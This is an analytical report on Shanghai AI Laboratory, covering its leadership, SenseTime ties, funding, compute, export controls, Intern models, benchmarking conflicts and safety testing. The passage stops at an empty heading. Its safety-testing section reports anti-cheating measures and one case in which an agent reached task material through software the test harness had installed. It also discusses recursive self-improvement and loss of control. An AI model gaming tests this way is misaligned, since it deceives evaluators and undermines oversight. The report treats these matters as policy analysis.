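This is much better evidence than the 2024 slide that IAPS discussed, though it doesn't prove that Pujiang Laboratory has national rank. The two laboratories are most likely either one organization with two names or two organizations with the same scientific leader and many of the same staff. 黄 gives Zhou's title at Pujiang only as chief scientist, so someone else may be its director and could outrank Zhou on some matters.

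Two other senior scientists, Qiao Yu and Lin Dahua, are often mentioned. Lin also works at SenseTime. It is unclear whether either has changed posts since the dates below.

| Post | Holder | Date of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Director and chief scientist | Zhou Bowen | September 2026 |
| Chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | July 2026 |
| Assistant director | Qiao Yu | July 2024 |
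| Leading scientist | Lin Dahua | Start date of November 2021 |
| Head of the council, if there is one | Unclear | None |
| Party secretary | Unclear | None |

### The SenseTime tie

Tang, the founder of SenseTime, attended the opening of the joint institute with CUHK in September 2021 as the laboratory's director. Alfred Sit, Hong Kong's innovation secretary, used the occasion to praise SenseTime as the "best illustration of a home-grown unicorn start-up".

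Tang's death ended that link at the top, but some staff also had ties to both organisations. Besides Lin, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names He Conghui and Liu Yu as examples, but it does not measure the overlap. He Conghui is a principal investigator at the laboratory and has worked on its InternLM models. The OpenDataLab page lists two SenseTime awards for He Conghui, an outstanding team prize in 2021 and the company's highest award in 2023. Companies usually give such prizes to their own staff, so He Conghui was very likely on a SenseTime team as late as 2023. The page lists no later SenseTime award, which may mean the connection has ended.

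None of the other six researchers on the page mentions SenseTime. One came from ByteDance and Microsoft, and two are consultants with university posts. The group also has 15 doctoral students in joint programs with universities, eight of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Universities now seem to be a more important source of people for this group than SenseTime, but groups that build computer-vision models could look quite different.

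In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell it American technology. In December 2021, while Tang was running the laboratory, the Treasury Department barred Americans from investing in SenseTime's shares. Both departments cited surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and the Treasury pointed to face-recognition software that could identify a person's ethnicity. SenseTime rejected the accusations.

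Neither measure was aimed at the laboratory, and neither forbids ordinary academic contact such as writing a paper together. But a foreign institution that wants to share controlled hardware or software with a team whose members may also work for SenseTime would have to find out who employs them. Public profiles are not a reliable source for this. He Conghui's, for example, lists WeChat as a previous employer and mentions SenseTime only under awards.

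Shared staff could also affect what the laboratory says about AI risk. A scientist with a second job at SenseTime has a commercial reason not to publish results that make the company's products look unsafe. The conflict would be strongest over surveillance, where the company and the state both have an interest in avoiding criticism. It would be weaker over biological weapons or loss of control, since SenseTime has no obvious reason to object to research on either.

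### How researchers choose projects

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhou described how the laboratory makes decisions about research. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026) reports two arrangements.

The laboratory has an academic committee for each field, with members nominated by young researchers. The committees jointly decide research directions, allocate resources and evaluate results. Zhou compared them to project managers for research and contrasted them with traditional Chinese institutes, where decisions come down from the head. Members are supposed to ignore academic titles and judge work only by whether it solves a real problem.

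The other is a frontier exploration center, which backs uncertain ideas that most of the field does not accept. It works roughly as follows:

1. A young researcher proposes an idea, without a long application, and explains what is new and different about it.
2. If the center selects the idea, the researcher gets extra computing power and people to explore it, outside the laboratory's main tasks.
3. If the idea works, it becomes a new main task or moves toward practical use. If it fails, the laboratory still counts the project as a success, because it has ruled out a wrong direction for the field.

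Zhou gave the example of a doctoral student whose idea the laboratory took up. The student became a trainee researcher and led a team larger than those of some senior researchers. In Zhou's view, an institution can separate rank from the power to lead a team.

As Zhou described them in a press interview, the committees have more power than the purely advisory one in the ministry's 2019 template. Zhou is the only source for this, and missing details make it hard to judge how much power has really shifted. Zhou didn't say how many committees there are or what share of computing power they control. It is also unclear whether the director can overrule them, who selects ideas at the exploration center, and what "put forward" means in practice, since the Chinese word (推举) can mean anything from informal nomination to a vote.

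The laboratory's main tasks are probably the real limit on the committees' authority. Zhou did not explain who sets these tasks, and only the exploration center works outside them. If they come from a contract with the city, the committees decide how to carry out an agenda that others have largely fixed. Zhou's comparison with project managers resembles Chen's request to the science commission a month earlier, although Chen wanted project managers to keep research tied to industry and Zhou stressed original ideas. The committees may be partly a local version of city policy, or Zhou and Chen may have used the same fashionable term.

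These arrangements could help safety research. Much safety research shows that something doesn't work, for example that a training method fails to remove a dangerous behavior, and the exploration center explicitly rewards such findings. A committee could also protect a safety project from a new director with other interests. However, bottom-up decisions don't inherently favor safety. Researchers who want to build better models may outnumber those who study risk, and a committee they dominate could give a safety team far less computing power than a sympathetic director would.

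### From research topics to public positions

Researchers who can choose their topics have some freedom to express views on risk, because they can do so through technical papers without stating those views outright. A team that tests many models and finds that most will help a user with a weapon has made an argument for stronger safeguards, even if its paper never mentions regulation. If committees choose the topics, the laboratory can produce such papers without its leaders having to endorse the conclusions first.

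Getting from there to a laboratory-wide position is a much bigger step, and Zhou described no role for the committees in it. He described their powers as covering directions, resources and evaluation. Those powers don't obviously extend to press statements, advice to government or decisions to withhold a model, and "evaluation of results" need not include a final say over publication. Likewise, the disagreement that the exploration center rewards is scientific.

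In practice, Zhou speaks for the laboratory, and he has expressed a substantive view on risk. On 17 July 2026 he told the World AI Conference that people should never hand over agency to AI faster than they can verify what it does, according to 界面新闻's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责，让渡代理权的速度，不应超过我们验证AI的能力* (2026). In the interview about the committees, he also praised China's leaders for consistently balancing development and safety over many years, and contrasted this with policy reversals between the two American parties and disagreements among European countries. Zhou may well believe all of this. He invites young researchers to challenge the consensus in their field, but he has not shown that they are also invited to challenge the government's AI policy, with which he publicly agrees.

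The hardest case would be a safety result that embarrassed the laboratory's sponsors, such as a finding that a model the city wanted to promote was too dangerous to release. A committee could probably approve the research, and the exploration center might even fund it. It is unclear whether the researchers could then publish the result without permission from Zhou, the Party secretary or someone in the city government.

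## Money and computing power

The city government funds Shanghai AI Laboratory, which gives officials some influence over it even if they never issue an order. The amount is unclear, as the laboratory does not appear to publish accounts and no official budget figure has been found for any year.

Press reports and web pages about the laboratory tend to mix up five kinds of funding:

| Kind of funding | How it works | Evidence for the laboratory |
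| --- | --- | --- |
| Core public funding | A government pays for staff and running costs | Good evidence that the city does this, but no amount |
| Competitive grants | Researchers apply for money for one project | The laboratory may apply, but no award has turned up |
| Support in kind | A government or partner provides land, buildings or computing time | It has premises in Xuhui district and a shared computing platform, but it is unclear who pays for them |
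| Income from companies | Companies pay for research, services or licenses | It has built models with SenseTime, but it is unclear whether either side paid the other |
| State investment funds | A fund buys stakes in companies and hopes for a return | None, and a research body is an unlikely recipient |

### What the city's accounts show

The plan for AI algorithms that IAPS cites as evidence of city funding covered 2021 to 2023. According to an article from the Shanghai Information Office, the reasoning behind the plan was that China's AI industry still relied heavily on open-source code and existing mathematical models, and would be at the mercy of others without core algorithms of its own. That is a good argument for funding basic research, but it is unclear whether the plan promised the laboratory a particular sum. Because the plan ended in 2023, it is also weak evidence of current funding.

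In the AI industry plan of December 2021, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization called for more money for AI from special funds at both city and district level, and for closer links with major national projects. The laboratory's public money may therefore come from several budgets, and someone who checks only one department could miss most of it.

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, the obvious department to check first, lists the 27 units that its 2025 accounts cover, from the city's science museum to a center for laboratory animals. The list includes neither the laboratory nor the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which is probably the laboratory's legal person.

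The commission's budget for 2026 (上海市科学技术委员会, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*) lists even small items, such as 3 million yuan for a brain-mapping platform and 50,000 yuan to update an exhibition of archives. Since the laboratory doesn't appear, it seems to be outside the group of institutions whose budgets the commission manages directly. That makes it a little less likely that the commission is its sponsor, although the commission could still pay it through project funds. For most of its research spending, the commission publishes only totals by category, without recipients.

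Those totals changed a lot during 2025. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission began the year with a budget of 6.16 billion yuan in city funds, and its accounts show that it spent 10.79 billion from the same source. Its main explanation is that finance officials add money for major national projects, and the city's matching funds for them, after the year has started. Three categories account for most of the increase:

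| Category | Budget at start of 2025 | Spending in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research projects | 1.17 billion yuan | 3.28 billion yuan |
| Transfer and spread of research results | 0 | 1.8 billion yuan |
| Laboratories and related facilities | 0 | 483 million yuan |

If the laboratory gets money as part of a national project, that money is probably among these additions and would not appear in the opening budget. The opening budget for 2026 is 6.26 billion yuan, again with nothing under laboratories and related facilities, and the accounts for the year will probably differ considerably from it.

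Procurement notices could fill some of the gaps, because Chinese public bodies usually have to advertise large purchases and publish the winning price. No notice naming the laboratory has turned up, but this is weak evidence that there are no notices for its purchases, since it may buy under its registered name or through a partner.

### Terms for national laboratories

In its report for 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission describes more generous terms for the national laboratories in Shanghai, which would apply if Shanghai AI Laboratory, or Pujiang Laboratory, is one of them. The commission promises these laboratories stable "local matching funds" (地方配套经费), an arrangement in which the local government adds its own share to central government funding for an institution or project. It also says that it gives the laboratories full autonomy in managing and using their funds,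 and that it will keep increasing its spending on their research tasks and staff.

Stable funding may matter more to a laboratory's leaders than the exact amount, because it lets them hire people for several years without worrying about the next grant. Autonomy over spending is also valuable, but it doesn't necessarily give a laboratory any say in how much money it gets.

A center under the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) also helps review the tasks entrusted to national laboratories in the city, according to the commission's 2026 budget. It supports an assessment before each task starts, another partway through and a full performance evaluation. The center has 4.69 million yuan for this and several unrelated jobs, such as running a telephone hotline, so the reviews are probably not very intensive. It is unclear whether a poor evaluation would cost a laboratory money.

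The commission gives no amounts, so none of this establishes what Shanghai AI Laboratory receives.

### The laboratory as a grant-giver

The laboratory also helps award research grants. In April 2025, it issued a joint call for proposals with the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. Nine technical topics could each have up to two projects, with 500,000 yuan per project for a year from July 2025. A tenth topic, on managing such research programs, offered up to three grants of at most 250,000 yuan each. One project per topic could then win a second grant, worth 1 million yuan for technical work or 250,000 yuan for the management study.

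The source of this money is unclear. Only the commission signed the notice, which suggests a city program. But applicants had to draw up their budgets under the laboratory's rules for its basic research fund, so the grants probably pass through the laboratory's accounts. Most likely, the city gives the laboratory money for basic research and the laboratory passes part of it on as grants.

The laboratory's role in the process is clearer:

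1. Applicants deliver five paper copies of their proposal to the laboratory's office in Xuhui by hand.
2. Reviewers choose the winners. The notice leaves the method of review to a later announcement, so the laboratory may or may not have the deciding vote.
3. The laboratory negotiates with each winning team over what it will produce, which targets it must meet and how to test the results. A team that can't reach agreement loses the grant.
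4. Teams whose work earns a rating of "excellent" can compete for the second grant, under criteria from the same negotiation.

The third step gives the laboratory influence over other people's research. For instance, it could require a team building a more autonomous agent to also measure how often the agent ignores instructions. It is unclear whether the laboratory has ever done anything like this.

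Most of the topics are about making models more capable, for example at planning long tasks. Two are useful for safety. One is about detecting AI-generated media and tracing it to the model that made it, and the other is about models whose answers people can trace to a source. None is about weapons misuse or loss of control, although several of the listed capabilities would make loss of control a more pressing problem. I wouldn't read too much into this, since the call is small and officially only a first batch.

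The winning teams on the management topic use surveys and interviews to judge how well the grant program works. They also negotiate their own terms with the laboratory, which helps run the program, so they have some reason to soften their criticism.

### Investment funds that finance companies

News about AI in Shanghai mentions much larger sums, but they are for companies. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) describes a 60 billion yuan national AI fund based in the city and a 22.5 billion yuan municipal "AI pilot fund". It also describes coupons for start-ups in two districts to spend on computing power, models and training text, worth up to 1 million yuan for each type.

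The city then promised companies a further 1 billion yuan a year for five years, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). Officials also want to let companies use computing power, data and models before paying for them.

Two older figures were also for the AI industry and are not evidence of the laboratory's budget: the 30 billion yuan of deals that He reported from the laboratory's unveiling, and the fund of up to 100 billion yuan in Shine's account of the 2019 plan.

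An investment fund normally buys shares, and a research laboratory usually has none to sell. The funds could help the laboratory indirectly, for example by investing in a company that its researchers founded or that pays it for research, but no such case has turned up.

### How much money is documented?

The most specific figure in circulation for the laboratory's annual budget is 5 to 8 billion yuan ($700 million to $1.1 billion). It comes from labindex's *PJLab*, an undated web profile that gives no source for it.

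One way to test the figure is to add up every sum that a named document ties to the laboratory:

| Period | Documented funding for the laboratory | Documented grants it helps to give out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 to 2024 | None | None |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | None | Up to 9.75 million yuan |
| Second phase, dates unclear | None | Up to 9.25 million yuan |
| Total | None | Up to 19 million yuan |

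The first-phase figure is the sum of eighteen technical grants of 500,000 yuan and three management grants of 250,000 yuan. The second-phase figure is the sum of nine technical grants of 1 million yuan and one grant of 250,000 yuan. Both are maximums, because the organizers could award fewer grants.

None of the laboratory's income is documented, and the only documented sum is 19 million yuan that goes to others. Even if all of it came out of the laboratory's own budget in a single year, it would be less than half a percent of 5 billion yuan. The small figure reflects how little information is public and is almost no guide to the laboratory's real size, because an institution that trains large models costs far more than 19 million yuan to run.

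The science commission's 2025 accounts show that it spent 4.96 billion yuan of city funds on the three categories that best fit a research laboratory: basic research projects, laboratories and related facilities, and research platforms. Even if the laboratory had received all of it, leaving nothing for the city's universities or its three national laboratories, the total would have been just short of the lower figure of 5 billion yuan. Some money could be in other categories, but 5 billion yuan would be about 45 percent of the commission's entire public funding for the year.

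The figure could therefore be right only if much of the money came from elsewhere. The central government is the most plausible source, especially if the laboratory has national rank. Another city department could contribute, or a state-owned company could pay for the computing hardware.

Labindex's explanation, that the city's AI pilot fund heavily subsidizes the laboratory, is less plausible. The fund is meant to finance companies, and a laboratory budget of 5 to 8 billion yuan a year would use up all 22.5 billion within three to five years. The profile also lists Qiao Yu as director, though Zhou Bowen held that post in September 2026, and treats the separate Shanghai Academy of AI for Science as part of the laboratory's work. Because of these mistakes and its anonymous source, the estimate deserves little weight.

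I guess that the laboratory's normal annual budget is below 5 billion yuan, though a big purchase of chips could bring spending in a single year close to that. I hold this view weakly because central funding for national laboratories is hard to see from outside, and a single published account could prove it wrong.

No budget figure has turned up for either of the two most similar institutions, BAAI in Beijing and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports that Peng Cheng has around 410 scientists but gives no budget figure. Missing accounts therefore seem common among Chinese laboratories of this type, and are not a sign that the Shanghai laboratory has something unusual to hide.

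### Computing power

Access to computing power can matter as much as money to a laboratory that trains large models. On 29 March 2026, the laboratory and several partners launched a computing platform and a database for AI in science, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026). "Super-intelligent" is probably a clumsy translation of the usual Chinese term, which combines the words for supercomputing and AI computing and does not refer to AI that surpasses humans.

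Scientific simulations and AI training often run on different machines that belong to different institutions. The platform is meant to address this with a shared scheduler that can send each job to a suitable machine with free capacity. The database offers scientific data in a form that researchers can use directly for training. The partners also announced joint projects on computing power, data and scientific uses.

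GMT8 Press gives no size, cost or chip type, and does not name the partners. A scheduler can send work to machines that a laboratory doesn't own, which can make the laboratory look better resourced than it is. If others own most of the machines, the laboratory depends on those owners as well as on its funders.

The only figure for the laboratory's own hardware again comes from labindex, which reports a dedicated cluster of more than 30,000 accelerators (chips for AI training) in Lingang, a development zone in southeast Shanghai. It also reports that the laboratory uses SenseTime's computing infrastructure for large training runs. It cites no source for either claim, but we can at least check whether the first is possible.

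City News Service puts Shanghai's total AI computing capacity in May 2026 at more than 160,000 petaflops, or roughly 8 percent of China's. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, manages roughly 0.31 petaflops in the number format most common in AI training. If each accelerator is about that fast, 30,000 of them would supply about 9,400 petaflops, or 6 percent of the city's total, which is a large but not implausible share for one laboratory.

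The cost of the cluster is another reason to think that the supposed budget of 5 to 8 billion yuan a year is too high. If each accelerator and its share of the server cost 150,000 yuan, a round number used only for illustration, the cluster would cost 4.5 billion yuan, or 900 million a year over five years. That would leave more than 4 billion a year for salaries, electricity and everything else.

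### Chinese chips and US export restrictions

It is unclear which chips the laboratory trains its models on. Its DeepLink software helps AI programs run on chips from different makers, including Chinese ones, so it has probably at least tested Chinese hardware. City policy makes this more likely. In its 2021 plan, the economy commission wanted the city's computing platforms to adopt AI chips more widely, as part of an effort to close China's gap in basic hardware and software.

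Peng Cheng is further along, or at least more open about it. According to MERICS, its "Cloud Brain" computing system has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, and now runs models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. Running a finished model is much easier than training a new one, so this doesn't show that Chinese chips could replace American ones for all of a laboratory's work.

Two kinds of US restriction could affect Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first applies to all of China. Since October 2022 the US government has required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the limits several times. These rules cover the laboratory regardless of how the US government views it.

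The second is the Entity List. It covers a much wider range of American technology, including ordinary equipment and software, but only for the organizations it names. It is unclear whether Shanghai AI Laboratory is on the list, under this or any other name. SenseTime's listing does not automatically extend to the laboratory.

The US Commerce Department has listed both comparable institutions, BAAI (in March 2025) and Peng Cheng. According to MERICS, Peng Cheng was listed because officials thought its work was likely to support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Peng Cheng also hosts a large simulated network for cybersecurity training, which the Chinese military is believed to use to practice attacks. The Shanghai laboratory has no documented military tie of this kind, which may make a listing less likely, but BAAI's case suggests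 that well-known work on AI safety doesn't prevent one.

If the Shanghai laboratory were listed, foreign researchers could still download its open models, because US export rules generally exempt published research. But an American group might need a license to lend it servers for joint safety tests or to give it unpublished software.

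## The Intern models and the laboratory's public mission

Most of the open models that foreign researchers can download from the laboratory belong to the Intern programme (书生, an old word for a scholar). Since 2021 the programme has moved from recognizing images to helping scientists plan and run experiments. This shift serves several goals of the laboratory's public sponsors, but it also means the laboratory builds the kind of AI whose risks some of its staff study.

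### From image recognition to science

The laboratory released the first model, INTERN, with SenseTime and several universities in November 2021. 雷峰网's *上海人工智能实验室*, a news page about the laboratory, lists Tsinghua University as one of the universities. According to the same page, SenseTime alone released a later version, 书生2.5, so the company was probably at least an equal partner in the early years. The laboratory then added InternLM, a family of language models, and InternVL, which handles both images and text.

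Science became the main focus with Intern-S1 in 2025. In *Intern-S1*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the model on more than 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific data. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is one of the paper's many authors.

| Date | Release | Main feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | INTERN | General model for images |
| 2025 | Intern-S1 | Scientific data, with a smaller "mini" version |
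| February 2026 | Intern-S1-Pro | One trillion parameters |
| July 2026 | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Similar science results from a smaller model |
| By September 2026 | Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview | Long research tasks |
| November 2026 | Sage S2.1 Flash | Use of tools and scientific software |

Intern-S1-Pro has one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 22 billion at a time. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) describes this design, called a mixture of experts. The model contains 512 small networks, or "experts", and selects eight of them for each piece of input. It can therefore store knowledge about many fields while needing far less computation than its size suggests.

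*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) argues that a scientific model has to be large because each science has its own notation and ways of reasoning. It compares this to translation, where a model needs more parameters to cover more languages. The developers made the new model by expanding Intern-S1 and training it on another six trillion tokens. Some of this data came from figures in scientific documents, captioned by an InternVL model.

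Five months later the laboratory released a much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B. It matched Intern-S1-Pro at designing molecules and generating material structures, according to 网易's *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026), a promotional article. The article presents a "Memory Decoder" as a core part of the new architecture. The developers themselves, in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), call it a separate extension. A small model trained on one field runs alongside the main model, and the system mixes their predictions of the next token:

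final prediction = (1 − λ) × main model + λ × memory

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and changes from token to token. The main model's parameters stay fixed, so adding biology can't overwrite the knowledge of other subjects stored in them. In the developers' test, a biology memory with 4 billion parameters raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32, a useful but modest gain.

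### The newest models

Atria Dawn Preview, one of the laboratory's newest models, starts from GLM-5.2, a model by the Beijing company Zhipu, according to 赵 (2026) in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*. Sage S2.1 Flash probably starts from Zhipu's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) appears to cite the same source for Sage's base model as for GLM-5.3-Flash, and Sage scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3-Flash on nearly every test. If Sage does start from that model, the laboratory's main contribution to both of its models is further training in science and tool use.

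The laboratory developed Sage with seven universities and institutes. 网易's *上海AI Lab开源Sage S2.1 Flash技术报告* (2026) reports one example in which the model, given a single instruction, searched 12,487 CT images for those belonging to one scan, put them in order and used medical software to build a 3D model of the bones.

The developers compared Sage with five other models on 33 tests, and Sage came first on four. The table shows some of the results, along with published scores for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, where available.

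| Test | Sage S2.1 Flash | Best of the five | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE-bench Lite (machine learning) | 90.3 | 89.2 | Not given |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about documents) | 72.2 | 69.7 | Not given |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.2 | 86.4 | Not given |
| APEX-Agents (professional tasks) | 61.7 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 60.6 | 76.5 | 89.9 |

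Sage is competitive at office and machine-learning work but well behind the best models at software engineering. The 33 tests cover areas such as coding, search and vision, so they are a poor guide to its ability in chemistry or biology.

赵 reports that Intern-S2 performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of long, rigorous mathematical proofs. According to 雷峰网, it also helped mathematicians prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, and the proof passed formal verification.

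### AGI for Science

The laboratory proposed "AGI for Science" (AGI4S) in 2024. Zhou explained the idea in a September 2026 speech, *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (周, 2026). He wants AI to go from being a tool for scientists to taking part in the whole research process, and eventually for AI and science to improve each other as partners. Despite its name, the plan doesn't require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

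Zhou's slogan for research is "the next coding". AI became good at programming partly because code gives fast, clear feedback, whereas experiments are slow and failed ones usually go unpublished. Peer review can also be unreliable, and Zhou mentioned papers that one conference rejected and the next named best paper. The laboratory's answer is to record the whole research process, including mistakes and corrections, so that models can learn from it.

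The main product of the plan is 书生·端砚, a science platform named after a type of inkstone, which the laboratory launched on 17 July 2026. It connects AI models, analysis software, experimental data and automated laboratory equipment, according to Xinhua. It upgrades an earlier platform from July 2025, and its stated features include data security and transparent operation, as 第一财经 reported. Zhou's speech suggests that research on such a platform should eventually work roughly like this:

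1. A scientist describes a problem.
2. AI searches the literature and data, then suggests hypotheses and a plan.
3. Simulations predict which options are worth trying.
4. An automated laboratory runs the experiments.
5. The results go back to the AI, which revises its hypotheses.

Zhou's main example was a project with Wuhan University on using electricity to make chemicals. The researchers faced nearly two million combinations of process conditions, and Zhou said the platform had cut development from between five and ten years to one or two. But the platform was two months old at the time and its predecessor 14 months old, so the figure must be partly an estimate or include earlier work.

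The plan sits awkwardly with the laboratory's research on loss of control. Zhou wants AI systems that keep improving themselves through research, even without clear outside feedback. The Sage developers also name "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to create better AI, as a longer-term goal. Many safety researchers worry that this process could exceed people's ability to check it. Zhou said that human judgment should always guide science, but did not explain in the speech how people would keep control of a system that improves itself.

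### What the public sponsors get

The programme closely fits the city's plans. In August 2026, 界面新闻 reported that Shanghai's new five-year plan for strategic industries calls for a base platform for scientific research led by artificial general intelligence, and for infrastructure to evaluate AI. The article does not name the laboratory, but the platform is so similar to AGI4S that the laboratory is the obvious candidate to build it. The laboratory also has experience with evaluation, so it could end up building both.

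Support for Chinese chips is another public goal. Shanghai Observer describes Intern-S1-Pro as designed to work with Chinese computing technology throughout. 网易 reports that the developers of Intern-S2-Preview-397B worked with the makers of software and hardware for Huawei's Ascend chips. This work helps Chinese chipmakers even if the laboratory still does some of its training on foreign chips, and neither account rules that out.

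The evidence that the programme supplies Shanghai's industry is weaker. Local companies can use the open models for free, but so can their competitors elsewhere. The laboratory's InternBootcamp training system turns tasks such as circuit design and financial modeling into exercises with automatic checks, and NetEase (网易) presents it as a cheap way to make specialized models for industry. No list of Shanghai customers has turned up, so it is hard to tell how much local companies rely on the models or the training system.

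### Release, licenses and filing

Zhou did not list model releases among the academic committees' powers, so it is unclear who decides on them. A director of a state-funded laboratory could probably approve routine releases alone, but a model with obvious military uses might need approval from higher authorities.

The laboratory has a strong record of open release, and Shanghai Observer reports that it plans to extend free commercial use. Developers can download the weights (the learned parameters) of Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview from a national supercomputing platform. But Zhou, the laboratory's director, told 范 and 江 that open and closed models both have value and that companies should choose according to their business model. The laboratory could therefore keep a future model closed without contradicting him.

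Intern-S1 has a standard software license, Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions. It is unclear whether every newer model has the same license. The choice of license could matter for safety, because some licenses for open models forbid uses such as weapons development. Such a ban is hard to enforce, but it gives the developer a legal basis for objecting.

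China's filing rules mostly concern public services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other national bodies issued in 2023:

- The rules cover services that a provider offers to the public in mainland China.
- Research institutions are exempt if they develop or use a model without offering it to the public.
- A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. In practice this includes general chatbots.
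- An app that uses a model someone else has already filed can usually go through a simpler local registration.

These rules would cover a public chatbot from the laboratory. They may not cover published weights, because they regulate services, and a file for developers to download isn't clearly a service to the public. A company that built a chatbot on an Intern model would normally have to deal with the regulator itself. Filing is therefore a poor check on what someone does with the downloaded weights in private.

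Developers had filed more than 200 large models in Shanghai by October 2026, according to 东方财富网's *上海累计超过200款大模型完成备案* (2026). The city official who gave this figure named no models, so we can't tell from it which Intern models have been filed.

### Building models and ranking them

The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a set of tools for testing AI models, with public rankings that include its own models and its competitors'. The Intern-S1-Pro developers tested their model with OpenCompass and two other toolkits. They had written one of these, AgentCompass, but had not yet released it, so outsiders could not have exactly repeated the tests that used it.

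A developer in this position can favor its own models without falsifying anything, because it chooses the tests and the settings. The Intern-S1-Pro results show how much these choices matter. The model came first among five on six of nine scientific tests, but on only two of twelve general ones. One of those two, an icon-drawing test, comes from a suite called InternSVG, which is presumably the laboratory's own. The results are too old to show how the laboratory's models compare with others today.

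One of the largest gaps was on a biology test, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 10.2. The Intern developers had trained their model on data made for that test, as they disclose in a separate comparison with a specialized biology model. OpenAI probably had not, so the gap partly reflects this difference in training. The Intern developers also switched off extended reasoning for seven of the nine scientific tests. It is unclear whether they did the same for competing models, which could have lowered the scores of those that rely on it.

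The code for OpenCompass is public, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests and find errors. This is less of a safeguard against a biased choice of tests. The Sage developers also sensibly keep scores copied from other companies' reports out of their main ranking, since those companies may have used different settings. A separate evaluation team, or an outside group that tests the laboratory's own models, would be a stronger safeguard, but it is unclear whether OpenCompass has either.

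A company with shareholders has a more direct conflict of interest, because a high ranking can bring in customers and raise its share price. The laboratory has no known shareholders and gives away much of its work. But it competes for staff and prestige, and Shanghai's policy for strategic research institutions ties funding to the city's evaluation of their results. A high position in its own rankings could help the laboratory justify its funding to officials.

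An evaluator that builds no models avoids this problem, although it may depend on developers for access or money. It may also know less about how developers train models than the laboratory, which both builds and evaluates them. The conflict would become more serious if the city put the laboratory in charge of official evaluations. Shanghai's companies would then need good results from a competitor, and the laboratory would have to decide how to report its own failures.

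### Safety testing of the Intern models

The laboratory does not appear to have published any safety condition for releasing an Intern model, such as a level of dangerous ability at which it would keep the weights private. The main comparisons for Intern-S1-Pro and Sage test ability, and none measures whether the model refuses to help with a weapon or an attack.

This matters for Sage because its developers trained it in cybersecurity. In one exercise, the model must write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program but has no such effect on the repaired version. In another, it must exploit a flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The exercises involve widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines in web browsers. Companies need these skills to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use them too. The developers isolated the exercises from the scoring system,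 mainly to stop the model from cheating, but this does not limit misuse after release.

Biology raises a similar problem. Sage accepts protein, DNA and RNA sequences, and Intern-S1-Pro's biology tasks include predicting how stable a protein is and how antibodies bind to their targets. These abilities could help researchers develop drugs, but more capable versions might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. We can't tell from the published scores how close the models are to providing that kind of help.

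Most of the safety-related measures the developers describe deal with cheating in training. The Sage team removes answers from the model's workspace and throws out attempts that exploit leaks. In one case, an agent reached task-related material through software that the test system had installed. The Intern-S2-Preview team hides the final tests until the model finishes working, and filters out unsafe or toxic material when creating some training tasks. These measures probably make the models more reliable, but a model that never cheats could still help a user with an attack.

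The laboratory's risk researchers may have tested Intern models in separate studies. But such tests can prevent misuse only if they happen before release and their results can delay it, because the laboratory can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

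## What an independent safety position is, and what the laboratory's record shows

Keeping a finished model private is an expensive way for a developer to act on worries about risk. Running a test or publishing a critical paper costs much less, and an institution may be free to do the cheap things but not the expensive ones. An independent safety position is a view on AI risk that an institution can reach, publish and keep even when its funders or supervisors would prefer another. It depends on at least five freedoms:

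- to choose which risks to study
- to publish results that a sponsor or partner would rather not see
- to criticize developers by name, including Chinese ones
- to disagree with state policy in public
- to hold back its own models

The laboratory's researchers have clearly chosen some of their own questions and criticized other developers. They have also published some unwelcome results, though none that would obviously embarrass a sponsor. No case has turned up in which the laboratory disagreed with state policy or held back a model on safety grounds.

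### What agreement with the state can prove

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, and Chinese officials talk about AI risk in similar terms. That similarity alone doesn't show that Zhou is repeating the official line, since he may have persuaded officials, or both may have drawn on the same foreign research.

Agreement with the government also doesn't prove that a laboratory is free to disagree, because a laboratory that could never contradict the government would look the same as a free one as long as its views matched the government's.

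The most useful cases for judging independence are those in which the laboratory had something to lose. Examples would be taking a position before officials did, keeping one after the official line changed, or publishing a finding that hurt someone powerful. Taking a position early may not show independence, because Chinese scientists often advise on policy, and one who speaks shortly before an official announcement may already know roughly what is in it.

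### The two meanings of 安全

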